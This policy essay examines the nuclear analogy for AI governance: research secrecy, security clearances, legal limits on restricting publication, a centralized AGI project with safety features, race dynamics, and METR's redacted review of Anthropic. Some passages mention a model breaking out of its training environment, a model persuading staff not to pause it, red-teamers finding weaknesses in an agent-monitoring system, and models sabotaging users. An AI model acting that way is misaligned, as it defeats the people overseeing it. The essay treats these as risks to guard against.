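Most writers who look to history for guidance on AI choose the atomic bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that make this comparison, grouped by whether they cover the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international agreements, or domestic safety rules. These works commonly acknowledge large differences between the two technologies. AI is software, which is easy to copy and hard to inspect, and it develops faster than nuclear technology did. It also has uses throughout the economy, and no event like Hiroshima has persuaded governments that they face a shared danger. Another difference Hatz lists is the "dominant role of private industry versus early state control".

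Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite these differences, and sometimes because of them. It supplies ideas, such as deterrence, that help people describe a rivalry precisely. It makes drastic proposals easier to discuss, since American officials seriously proposed in 1946 to hand atomic energy to an international body. It can also show what will not work. Inspectors can count and weigh uranium but not software, so several authors propose controlling advanced chips instead. Chips aren't fully comparable to uranium either, because someone who copies a trained model has the finished product and needs far fewer chips to run it than its makers needed to train it.

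Her conclusion partly reflects how she chose the works. She included only those that engaged closely with a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, and few writers who think the comparison worthless would have met those criteria. Her review is therefore good evidence of how scholars use the analogy, but weaker evidence that they are right to use it.

The works she reviewed tend to be sceptical of secrecy. Ord expects that key ideas about AI would leak even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos, and that rivals would stay close behind. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the failed plans for international control, argue that secrecy can also harm the side that keeps it, because officials who can't discuss a problem freely make worse decisions about it. The NSA's pause will test both claims. But all of these authors reason largely from a single case, as Zaidi and Dafoe warn.

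Gibbons thinks the analogy is misdirecting policy and that analysts have neglected three parts of it: who is in command, how safety works, and the Manhattan Project label itself. She finds the comparison partly useful for thinking about command, because in both cases one person has too much power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of a frontier lab can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But a missile does its damage directly, whereas a released model does harm through the many people who later misuse it, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release.

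Part of this argument was already weaker by the time she wrote. In June the Commerce Department had overruled a company's decision to keep two models on the market, so the heads of the labs no longer had the final word. If VandeHei is right about the NSA, they had the final word even less often than the public thought. Her worry about concentrated power still applies, since a few officials working in secret may now share the decision with a few executives.

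The Manhattan Project is also an imperfect guide to AI mobilization because it had a single customer, while frontier AI has many customers and uses, and most of its researchers work on problems that no official has chosen. The cryptography pause is the exception, since it concerns a narrow body of knowledge with great military value that a few laboratories hold and an intelligence agency wants to control. The nuclear comparison fits that part of AI research much better than it fits the whole. One large difference is that a country could not build a bomb without uranium or plutonium, whereas a rival looking for the same mathematical weakness needs only a good enough model, enough computing power and time.

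## What would mobilization do to publication and careers in AI?

The frontier labs already keep their most valuable methods secret, so official secrecy would change less for them than for universities, which still publish most AI research. It could affect careers more, because many AI researchers in the United States are not citizens and cannot get a security clearance.

### Six ways to restrict a result

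| Route | Whom it reaches | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Researchers who want government money or business | The labs pay for most of their own research |
| Prepublication review | People who have agreed to it, often to get a clearance | Voluntary for everyone else |
| Secrecy order | Inventors who apply for a patent | A lab can keep a method as a trade secret instead |
| Classification | People with access to information the government owns or controls | No law extends it to private AI research |
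| Export control | Anyone who shares controlled technology with foreigners | Covers only the technology that officials choose to control |
| Licensing | Companies that want to release a model | Probably needs a new law |

Contract terms and prepublication review are the hardest restrictions to challenge in court, because the researcher agrees to them. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review, even though the government did not claim that his book revealed classified information. A lab employee who accepted a clearance would probably take on a similar duty.

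Export controls can restrict people who never agreed to any restrictions. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes how the Commerce Department applied this rule in June 2026, when it required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use two of its models. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it shut off the models for everyone, including its own foreign employees.

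All of these routes can hide a result while the research continues. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would go further and ban some research, including work on more efficient AI chips. It suggests that governments start by restricting publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Such a ban would end the careers of some researchers who could have kept working, less visibly, under secrecy.

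### Which restrictions would survive in court?

Mark and Scher (2025) give the fullest answer in *Governing AI R&D*. Their doubts about classification are more persuasive because they favour both classifying dangerous AI research and licensing models.

The First Amendment protects speech, so its protection of AI research depends on which parts of AI count as speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, because people write them, read them and discuss them with colleagues. They do not expect courts to protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because weights instruct a machine and nobody uses them to express an idea. They base this distinction largely on Daniel Bernstein's encryption case, which never produced a binding ruling. If they are right, the government has more freedom to restrict a finished model than to suppress the ideas behind it.

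Classifying private research would be a "prior restraint", a ban on speech before it happens, and courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher take their test from that case. It allows a ban only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The judge in the *Progressive* case thought a hydrogen bomb design was dangerous enough to meet that test. In September 2025 Mark and Scher doubted that AI research would meet it, because nobody had demonstrated that it could cause comparable destruction.

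The government would have a better case for suppressing papers on the weaknesses in encryption that the labs have since found, because criminals and spies could use a published attack immediately. It would still struggle to suppress a paper on training models more cheaply, since any harm would depend on what other people later built.

Licensing has better prospects. Courts accept it if the government sets clear standards, decides promptly, allows appeals to a judge and has to justify each refusal. They are also more lenient towards rules that don't single out particular subjects or opinions. Even if a court decided that safety tests restricted what a model could output, the government could cite a 2010 Supreme Court ruling that upheld a ban on teaching peaceful conflict resolution to terrorist groups. The Court did not require proof that the groups were about to attack the United States.

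The American system of 2026 would do badly on clear standards, because the administration has refused to explain how its testing works. But if model weights are not speech, a company could not use the First Amendment to challenge a ban on releasing them.

A company could still argue that Congress had never authorized the ban. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that existing law authorizes neither the classification of AI research nor general licensing. They think the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for his 2023 AI order, is meant to secure supplies for defence, not to keep products off the market. In June the Commerce Department achieved much the same result with export controls, but it lifted them after two weeks of negotiation,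 so the courts had little chance to test them.

Making new rules would also be slow. The White House budget office can take 90 days to review a major draft rule, the public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a final review can take another 90. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this process. An exemption would help regulators keep up with the technology, but it would remove one of the few chances outside researchers have to object before a restriction takes effect.

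### Misuse, theft and rediscovery

The best argument for restricting publication is that once a dangerous method is in print, terrorists and rival governments can get it without doing the research themselves. Someone who understood the physics of the atomic bomb still needed uranium or plutonium. Mark and Scher point out that the physical barriers are much lower in AI, so knowledge gets a would-be builder further. This makes dangerous ideas more important to protect but also harder to contain, because anyone with a computer can share them and begin to test them.

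The other main argument is the risk of theft. Protecting model weights from foreign governments would take "a level of security never seen before", according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that the Chinese government recruits people with family or financial ties to China, and that many researchers at American labs are Chinese nationals. These are reasons for better locks, access logs and vetting, but not for limits on publication, because the risk of theft applies only to what labs have not published.

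However, others may soon find the same results. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) found that China has become the largest contributor to NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), American institutions contributed to 64 of the 100 most-cited AI papers from 2021 but 46 of those from 2024, while China's count rose from 33 to 41. Chinese models came within a few months of American ones while American labs were already withholding their main methods, so making that secrecy official might not widen the gap much.

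A broad publication rule would therefore affect mainly the wrong people, because most of the researchers who still publish do not train the most capable models. Universities produced 68 percent of AI publications in 2024 and companies 11 percent. According to United Nations University, companies built more than 90 percent of the notable models of 2025 but contributed only six of the most-cited papers of 2024, down from 19 of those of 2022. Citation counts for recent papers will change, so the 2024 figure is provisional.

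Secrecy also removes outside checks on research. *Secret Innovation* uses a theoretical model to argue that researchers may exploit secrecy even when they want the same things as their managers, and that managers fail to monitor them even when monitoring is free. It illustrates this with two CIA projects. The MKULTRA mind-control experiments produced no reliable method of control, while the CORONA reconnaissance satellite photographed the Soviet Union. Weak oversight makes a bad project harder to stop, though it does not ruin every project.

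### Secrecy and the Baruch Plan

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) argue in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that secrecy can also mislead the officials who impose it. They studied the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, and the debates around it.

Much of their evidence concerns General Groves, who decided who could see what. Late in the war, Bush, Conant and Szilard thought the Soviet Union could find good uranium ore and build a bomb fairly quickly, but the secrecy rules kept them from making their case. Groves expected a long American monopoly, though the Soviet Union went on to test a bomb in 1949. He told critics that they did not know the facts, and he persuaded President Truman. Much of the public also believed him because he presumably had the most secret information.

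American military planners did not know how many atomic bombs their country had. In January 1946 they planned an attack on 17 Soviet cities that required 196 bombs, half of them in reserve. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. This is Zaidi and Dafoe's most convincing example, because the mistake is easy to measure and the planners could have avoided it if someone had told them the number.

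Zaidi and Dafoe's argument about trust is harder to prove. Support for international control fell after news of Soviet spies broke in February 1946, and they think the public panicked more easily because it knew so little. Secrecy may also have increased mistrust between the United States and the Soviet Union. But the two governments had many other reasons to distrust each other, and Zaidi and Dafoe think the negotiations would probably have failed anyway. They also acknowledge that secret talks can help rivals cooperate, as they did before President Nixon's visit to China.

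Zaidi and Dafoe recommend that governments balance any expansion of secrecy with a wide range of advisers and keep technical experts involved in major decisions. AI officials could easily repeat Groves's mistake of overestimating the American lead. The value of the cryptography pause, for example, depends on how soon China could find the same weaknesses. If only a few people with clearance can see the evidence, nobody else can correct them when they overestimate how long that would take.

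### Where AI researchers come from and where they go

About 70 percent of the leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, according to *Voices of Innovation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. China was the most common place of origin. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, it named 11 new researchers, all of them immigrants and seven of them born in China, as Metz and Tan (2025) reported in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*.

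Most top Chinese AI researchers who come to the United States stay. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked 100 researchers who had earned their first degrees in China and were working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of those still at American institutions, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

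The ten who left for China included some very influential people, such as Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and then founded Moonshot AI. American start-ups now build on its Kimi models. Fewer researchers may also be arriving. The net flow of AI researchers and inventors into the United States fell by about 92 percent between 2022 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI figures that leave out China, though more still arrived than left.

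Few AI specialists go into government. About 63 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to industry in 2024, 32 percent went to universities, and under 5 percent went to government, according to Stanford HAI. The Rad Lab could borrow professors from their universities for a year. Federal agencies can still borrow professors under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and share the cost of their salaries, but the act excludes for-profit companies, where much of the expertise now is.

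An agency can hire a company's researcher as a consultant, but not to do work that the agency's regular employees already do. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) found that even the faster hiring routes usually take three to six months. Recruits from the labs may also have to sell their shares and accept limits on later work. The government would find it easier to leave researchers on company payrolls, as OSRD did, and apply its security rules at the companies.

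### A clearance rule applied to a hypothetical team

The NSA has considered requiring clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry. Suppose a frontier lab has ten people looking for weaknesses in encryption, none of whom holds a clearance. The team is hypothetical because the labs do not publish their employees' citizenship, and figures on birthplace or education can't replace it, since many immigrants become citizens. The table compares a clearance rule with the milder deemed-export rule, which treats permanent residents like citizens.

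| Members of the hypothetical team | Clearance rule | Deemed-export rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 citizens born in the US | Can apply | Keep working |
| 2 naturalized citizens, one with parents in China | Can apply, but family abroad may cause delay or refusal | Keep working |
| 2 permanent residents, from Britain and India | Not eligible, though they might get limited access | Keep working |
| 3 Chinese citizens on work visas | Not eligible, though they might get limited access | Each needs a licence |

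All ten would have to stop work the day a clearance rule took effect. The Institute for Law & AI reports that a Secret clearance takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most tightly held intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. Interim clearances could bring some people back sooner. But unless the others got special permission, the team would have at most five members after a year, or four if officials turned down the one with parents in China.

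The excluded researchers would still know everything they had learned before the rule took effect. For this reason, Bush argued in 1942 that doubtful physicists might be safer inside the atomic project than outside it. If the excluded researchers felt unwelcome and left the country, they could take their knowledge with them, as Qian Xuesen did. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* similarly warns, based on atomic history, that security measures can backfire if they drive scientists out of conscientious projects.

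The cleared members would be harder to replace, which might raise their pay, but they could not show their secret results to a university considering hiring them. They would also need a new clearance if they spent more than two years away from classified work. Some researchers would probably avoid the subject, much as some small companies left fields where most of their wartime patents became secret.

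Citizenship is also a poor test of loyalty. A citizenship requirement would have excluded Enrico Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen when his team started the first reactor in 1942, but admitted Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, both American-born, who passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union.

Just Security proposes vetting people according to what they could steal or damage. Most employees would need only a basic check, while those who could copy a model's weights would face close scrutiny of their finances, travel and foreign contacts. The lab would also record what its staff asked unreleased models and what the models produced. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 already offers companies help with vetting. All ten members might keep working under this system, though the three Chinese citizens would still need licences for controlled technology. The government's policy is to refuse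 such licences for military technical data.

Political pressure favors stricter rules. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in January 2026 Tom Cotton and ten other Republican senators urged the Energy Department to remove Chinese nationals from its laboratories to protect the Genesis Mission. Administration officials also considered barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, but dropped the idea from the June executive order after companies objected.

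### When the emergency has no end date

Wartime researchers could expect secrecy to loosen when the enemy surrendered. The rivalry with China over AI has no comparable endpoint, and neither did the Cold War, when Congress extended the power to issue secrecy orders into peacetime. Anyone who restricts AI research now would therefore have to plan how the restriction will end.

A fixed end date worked well in 1945, when nearly all wartime secrecy orders on patents ended on one day. But the war was over, so agencies had little reason to object. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, is a better guide to a contest that doesn't end in a surrender. Congress set 16 of the act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The other two lapsed only in 2020. An end date forces Congress to decide whether to keep the powers,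 but continued fear of the enemy can lead it to renew them.

Regular review has a worse record. Patent secrecy orders have needed yearly renewal since 1951, yet agencies still lift far fewer than they add. Officials risk being blamed for releasing something dangerous but are seldom blamed for keeping something harmless secret. Mark and Scher want frequent reviews of AI rules because tests of dangerous capabilities go out of date within months. That is a good reason to update the rules, but the patent orders suggest that an agency that wants secrecy will seldom end it after its own review.

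Narrow rules have better historical support. The rules on atomic secrets let officials release basic science decades before much of the information on weapons. In 1954 Congress also relaxed the test for releasing atomic information, letting officials publish it if doing so posed no "undue risk". A narrow rule does not expire by itself, but it leaves less to release later. Such a rule would be easy to write for a particular attack on a cipher, but much harder to write for a training method that could improve both medical research and weapons.

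Outside reviewers helped in the 1940s. Tolman's committee of scientists pressed for more openness than the Army had allowed, and reviewers went on to approve most of the atomic documents they examined. The appeals committee in the voluntary cryptography scheme of 1981 is weaker evidence that outside review helps, because the NSA objected to so few papers.

People who review secrecy decisions would need security clearances before a dispute began, since getting a clearance can take longer than an AI result stays new. The Institute for Law & AI has proposed a reserve corps of cleared outside experts for emergencies, and those experts could also do these reviews. They would be more useful if an agency needed their approval to renew a restriction, because officials would then have to persuade someone who did not share their reasons for caution.

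Some restrictions could end after an event instead of on a set date. For example, the government could release the findings on encryption once organizations have replaced the vulnerable systems. Some organizations will take much longer than the labs, so officials would still have to decide when enough systems had been replaced.

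## What would mobilization do to AI safety?

Rules that limit who may do or publish AI research also limit who can notice and report dangers. The dangers in wartime laboratories were mostly radiation, explosives, chemicals and germs. AI safety researchers worry that a rival will steal a model, that someone will misuse one (for example, to make a biological weapon), or that people will lose control of a system whose goals they did not intend. These dangers would be greatest with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of mental work.

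No government has taken over the frontier labs, so predictions about what would happen rest on the history of other technologies and on how the labs behave now.

### The case for a single project

A lab that stops to fix a safety problem may lose ground to one that carries on. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that Anthropic's 2024 safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious competitor was overtaking it. If the government moved all frontier development into one project, no American competitor could gain by ignoring the rules. Intelligence agencies could help guard the models, and the project could use part of its lead over China to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that a healthy lead would provide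 the "margin to get AI safety right".

The argument assumes, first, that American companies hurry because they compete with each other. That is partly true, but a single project would still have a foreign rival. The Manhattan Project had no American competitor and hurried anyway. A government can also slow companies down by imposing the same limits on all of them, without taking them over. Some companies say they want this. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, says the company's chief executive called in September for AI companies to "pace the frontier". A British MP's question in UK Parliament's *USA: Anthropic* (2026) refers to a decision by Anthropic to pause the release of its next model, though the minister's answer did not confirm it.

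The claim about security has better support. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reported that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. A lab at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not a capable foreign government. RAND found that companies might need their own government's help to keep such an attacker out. But a central project would give spies and attackers a single target, and its surveillance of staff might put off talented researchers.

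The weakest assumption is that whoever is ahead would use that lead to slow down. Work on the atomic bomb did not slow when Germany, the rival that had justified it, surrendered in May 1945. A government that created an AI project to beat China would probably find it just as hard to stop.

### Deadlines, rivals and missing critics

Opponents of mobilization argue that managers facing a deadline would postpone safety work and justify the risk by pointing to a rival. Secrecy would then stop outsiders from checking whether the rival is close or the project is safe. If something went wrong, officials could hide it, so nobody else would learn from it.

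Each of these steps has happened before. An OSRD memorandum excused a fatal flamethrower explosion as a normal risk of accelerated work, and the Atomic Energy Commission hid the plutonium injections to avoid lawsuits. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that several Manhattan Project scientists later thought wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their work less cautious. They had gone ahead with the first atomic test despite what they considered a very small chance that it would ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton later said that it would have been better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

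People have misjudged rivals in AI too. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and American technology shares plunged. Later analysis suggested that the model's performance was predictable from existing trends.

But secrecy does not always make research less safe. Camp Detrick protected its staff well while its main work was secret, because it needed them healthy. The leaders of an AI project would have a similar reason to prevent theft or loss of control, since either could ruin the project. They would have less reason to worry about harm to outsiders that might appear years later. Detrick's staff could also learn from hundreds of small accidents, whereas the first serious loss of control over an advanced AI might be irreversible.

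Outsiders now find problems that insiders miss, as the argument about critics assumes. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, concluded that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, to the small size and the wording of a staff survey the company had relied on. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents for misbehaviour and had found several new weaknesses.

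The companies had invited these critics in, and a government project could do the same if the critics had clearances. Mobilization could therefore keep some outside critics, but there would probably be fewer of them, and officials would choose them.

### Leaks and postponed safety work

A project that plans to race first and make its system safe later needs to keep its lead until the end, and Ord doubts that it could. Soviet spies got into even Los Alamos, so he expects key ideas to leak again and rivals to be close behind when the leading project reaches its final stage. The project would then have little time for any safety work it had postponed.

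Suppose a project is twelve months ahead of its rival and has left six months of safety work for the end. If a theft cuts its lead to three months, the project must either skip half of that work or let the rival overtake it. By some estimates, American models' lead over Chinese ones is already about three months.

Ord draws hints from the history of the bomb but warns against relying on it as a detailed guide to AI. In one respect, AI would leave even less time. Even with stolen designs, the Soviet Union needed four years after Hiroshima to test its own bomb, whereas someone who stole a trained model could use it as soon as they had enough chips to run it. But a rival who stole only research ideas would still have to train a model, which takes far more chips.

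The practical lesson is to do safety work throughout a project, but this is not always possible. Models sometimes develop abilities that surprise their makers, so researchers may not be able to study a danger until they have built a system that poses it. Even a project that had been careful from the start would need to reserve time for studying such dangers.

### A race that defeats its own purpose

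In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) criticize the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Supporters of the race assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, one that could overcome even an enemy's nuclear deterrent, and that governments understand this and act to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and draw three conclusions.

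First, racing could cause a war. If China believed that an American project would leave it defenceless, it might attack data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded. Better security would not solve this problem. If spies can get into the project, China keeps up and the United States gains no advantage, but keeping them out gives China more reason to attack. A project could escape this dilemma only in three cases. Its rivals might not understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have no reason to race. They might be unable to tell how close the project was to success, but that is unlikely for such a large project. Or they might think they could win the race themselves, but that would mean a close race with no time to spare for safety.

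Racing would also make the system harder to control. To gain an advantage over every other army and AI, it would have to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Finally, the few people who controlled a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign enemies, so a project meant to defend democracy could end it.

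A rational government might race to build superintelligence if holding back seemed riskier. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers these outcomes equally bad, building looks like the smaller risk. But if inspections could reduce the 20 percent to 5, the same reasoning would favour holding back.

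They call this situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back, but only if the other does too. The payoffs below are theirs, arranged to fit that definition, and higher numbers are better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| US races | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

Let p be the probability that China holds back. On average, the United States gets 10p if it holds back and 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1 if it races. Holding back is better when 10p > p + 1, or when p is above one ninth (about 11 percent). This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

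The numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the value given to racing alone. If that were 9 instead of 2, the United States would need to be more than 50 percent sure that China would hold back before doing so itself. If it were more than 10, racing would always be better. People who trust the American government to control a superintelligence and use it well would choose a high number, and they are also the most likely to want a race. The argument should persuade leaders who doubt that they could control the system, but it gives confident leaders little reason to stop.

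Katzke and Futerman's optimism about inspections also depends on superintelligence needing huge data centres that satellites can see. They acknowledge that more efficient methods, or training spread across many sites, would make a secret project easier to hide. This problem has become more serious if AI itself now finds many of the efficiency improvements, because satellites can't see the research that produces them.

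Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

These arguments apply to racing to superintelligence, not to every kind of mobilization. Katzke and Futerman say a country can pursue a general lead in technology without such a race. The Genesis Mission, which applies AI to problems in other sciences, gives China much less reason to fear for its survival than a secret superintelligence project would.

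### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, but she proposes seven features intended to make such a project less dangerous if it happens. Her proposals draw on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, though she does not say how many people she interviewed or how far they agreed.

| Feature | How it would work | What it is meant to prevent |
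|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical teams report regularly, after large increases in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed ability | Leaders hearing of a danger too late |
| Pause protocols | Any member of the technical staff can halt training | A dangerous run continuing while staff seek permission |
| Board oversight | Civilian experts can legally block training or use of a model | Project leaders approving their own work |
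| Audit and risk monitoring | One team tests the safety methods and another only estimates risk | Hidden flaws, and risk estimates that suit the schedule |
| Geopolitics division | A separate office tracks rivals and plans for crises | False alarms about a race, and unplanned escalation |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with a treaty | Talks failing because neither side can check the other |
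| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI researchers may do and how much they may speed up the work | Research moving too fast for people to supervise |

The pause works much like the cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota production line. A junior researcher who saw a model trying to break out of its training environment could ask a designated colleague to halt the run. That colleague would have no contact with the model, so the model could not talk them out of it. The researcher might have to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams within an hour, and the board would decide on any long pause. A saboteur could use the pause to delay the project, but only briefly.

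The board would also vote before and after the main stage of training, before anyone in the project used the model, and before the model received new permissions. Each time, the technical team would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step was safe. A supermajority of the board would have to agree.

Some features would correct mistakes of the atomic programme. The Atomic Energy Commission could ignore its reactor safety committee, whereas this board's decisions would be binding. The reasons for separating the people who estimate risk from those who manage the project are similar to the reasons for separating nuclear regulation from promotion in 1974. An office that tracked rivals without building anything would have less reason to exaggerate their progress.

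The main difficulty, as Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges, is that nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A project that followed her rules would therefore have to pause, perhaps for a long time. The features would make the project safer largely by slowing it down. A government in a hurry would be tempted to drop them, so Congress would have to write the board's powers into law before the project began. Congress could also require private companies to adopt most of these features, so they are not in themselves a reason to centralize.

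The limit on automated research may be the hardest to keep. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a hard cap on the speed-up, but if a project's leaders feared that China had no cap, they would be under pressure to raise their own.

### An allied partnership

Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models jointly, in partnership with companies. They would start with a pilot project, increase investment as they learned from it, and eventually bring in the remaining projects. Extensive security controls would protect the sites. Companies and countries would have a strong reason to join because the partnership would give them access to the advanced chips they need.

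He argues that this would be safer, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one company or one country. Other governments could object to a reckless decision, and no single leader would control the result. A pilot would also let the partners find problems before they had spent most of the money, which a crash programme seldom allows.

But with more partners, more people could leak secrets. The spy Klaus Fuchs, for example, reached Los Alamos with the British mission. Belfield also leaves agreements with adversaries until the last stage, after the partnership has absorbed the other projects. Until then, China might see an alliance of its rivals gathering the world's best chips and researchers, which Katzke and Futerman think could provoke an attack.

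Belfield's plan is based on the assumption that frontier training will keep getting more expensive, so that few companies or countries can afford it alone. He expected that by 2030 a single training run might need a data centre using 5 gigawatts, about as much power as a city of a million people. He acknowledges that his proposals would make less sense if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power.

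### What METR could not publish

Anthropic's dealings with METR in late 2026 show how hard it is to check a frontier lab's safety even without mobilization. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Faster research leaves less time to find and fix safety problems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

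Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

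Readers can't check much of the evidence behind some claims about AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing.

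METR's access had already revealed uncertainty that did not appear in Anthropic's public risk report. That report, published in August, put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the unpublished version put the central estimate just below two but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

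A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full report. On 4 December, White refused, though she accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), asking to see the report in confidence by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee. He also said that Anthropic's explanation added to his concern that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

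Anthropic's reason may be sincere. If AI research is accelerating dangerously, helping every competitor accelerate too would make matters worse. But the same argument would justify withholding almost any evidence about the speed of progress, and Anthropic also profits from the secrecy.

### What could be published, and who could check the rest

Findings about containing a model are usually the easiest to publish. Camp Detrick could describe its safety cabinets without explaining how to make a weapon, and an AI lab can describe how it limits what an agent may do on a computer. Labs can also report accidents and near misses. A flaw in a monitoring system is riskier to publish because an attacker could exploit it, but a lab can fix it before publishing. Ding's work on nuclear locks suggests that governments could share simple safety ideas like these even with rivals.

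Conclusions about risk can also be public, as METR's were, but the supporting evidence is harder to release. Details of how much computing power a lab used and which methods improved its models would show competitors what to copy. Detailed results from testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon might help someone make one. Some safety methods also make models more useful, so publishing them would help competitors improve their products.

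Someone other than the developer would have to check whatever stays secret. METR has the technical skill and could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's reports. It had seen an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or makers, and had reviewed what the company removed from the public version (METR, 2026). But METR works at a lab only if the lab agrees. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also relies on companies' cooperation to test leading models before release. A committee of legislators has more authority in its own country but less expertise, and would probably need an evaluator such as METR to explain the evidence.

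A government project would change who could see the work. It would not need to hide its methods from American competitors, as companies do, and cleared members of Congress could read reports that companies don't have to show them now. An inspector general with technical staff could investigate complaints from inside the project. But a British committee would be less likely to see anything, and an evaluator who revealed a classified finding could go to prison.

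METR was able to tell the public that evidence was missing because its agreement with Anthropic gave it that right. Evaluators of a secret government project would need the same right in law, because officials could otherwise classify even the fact that they had removed evidence.
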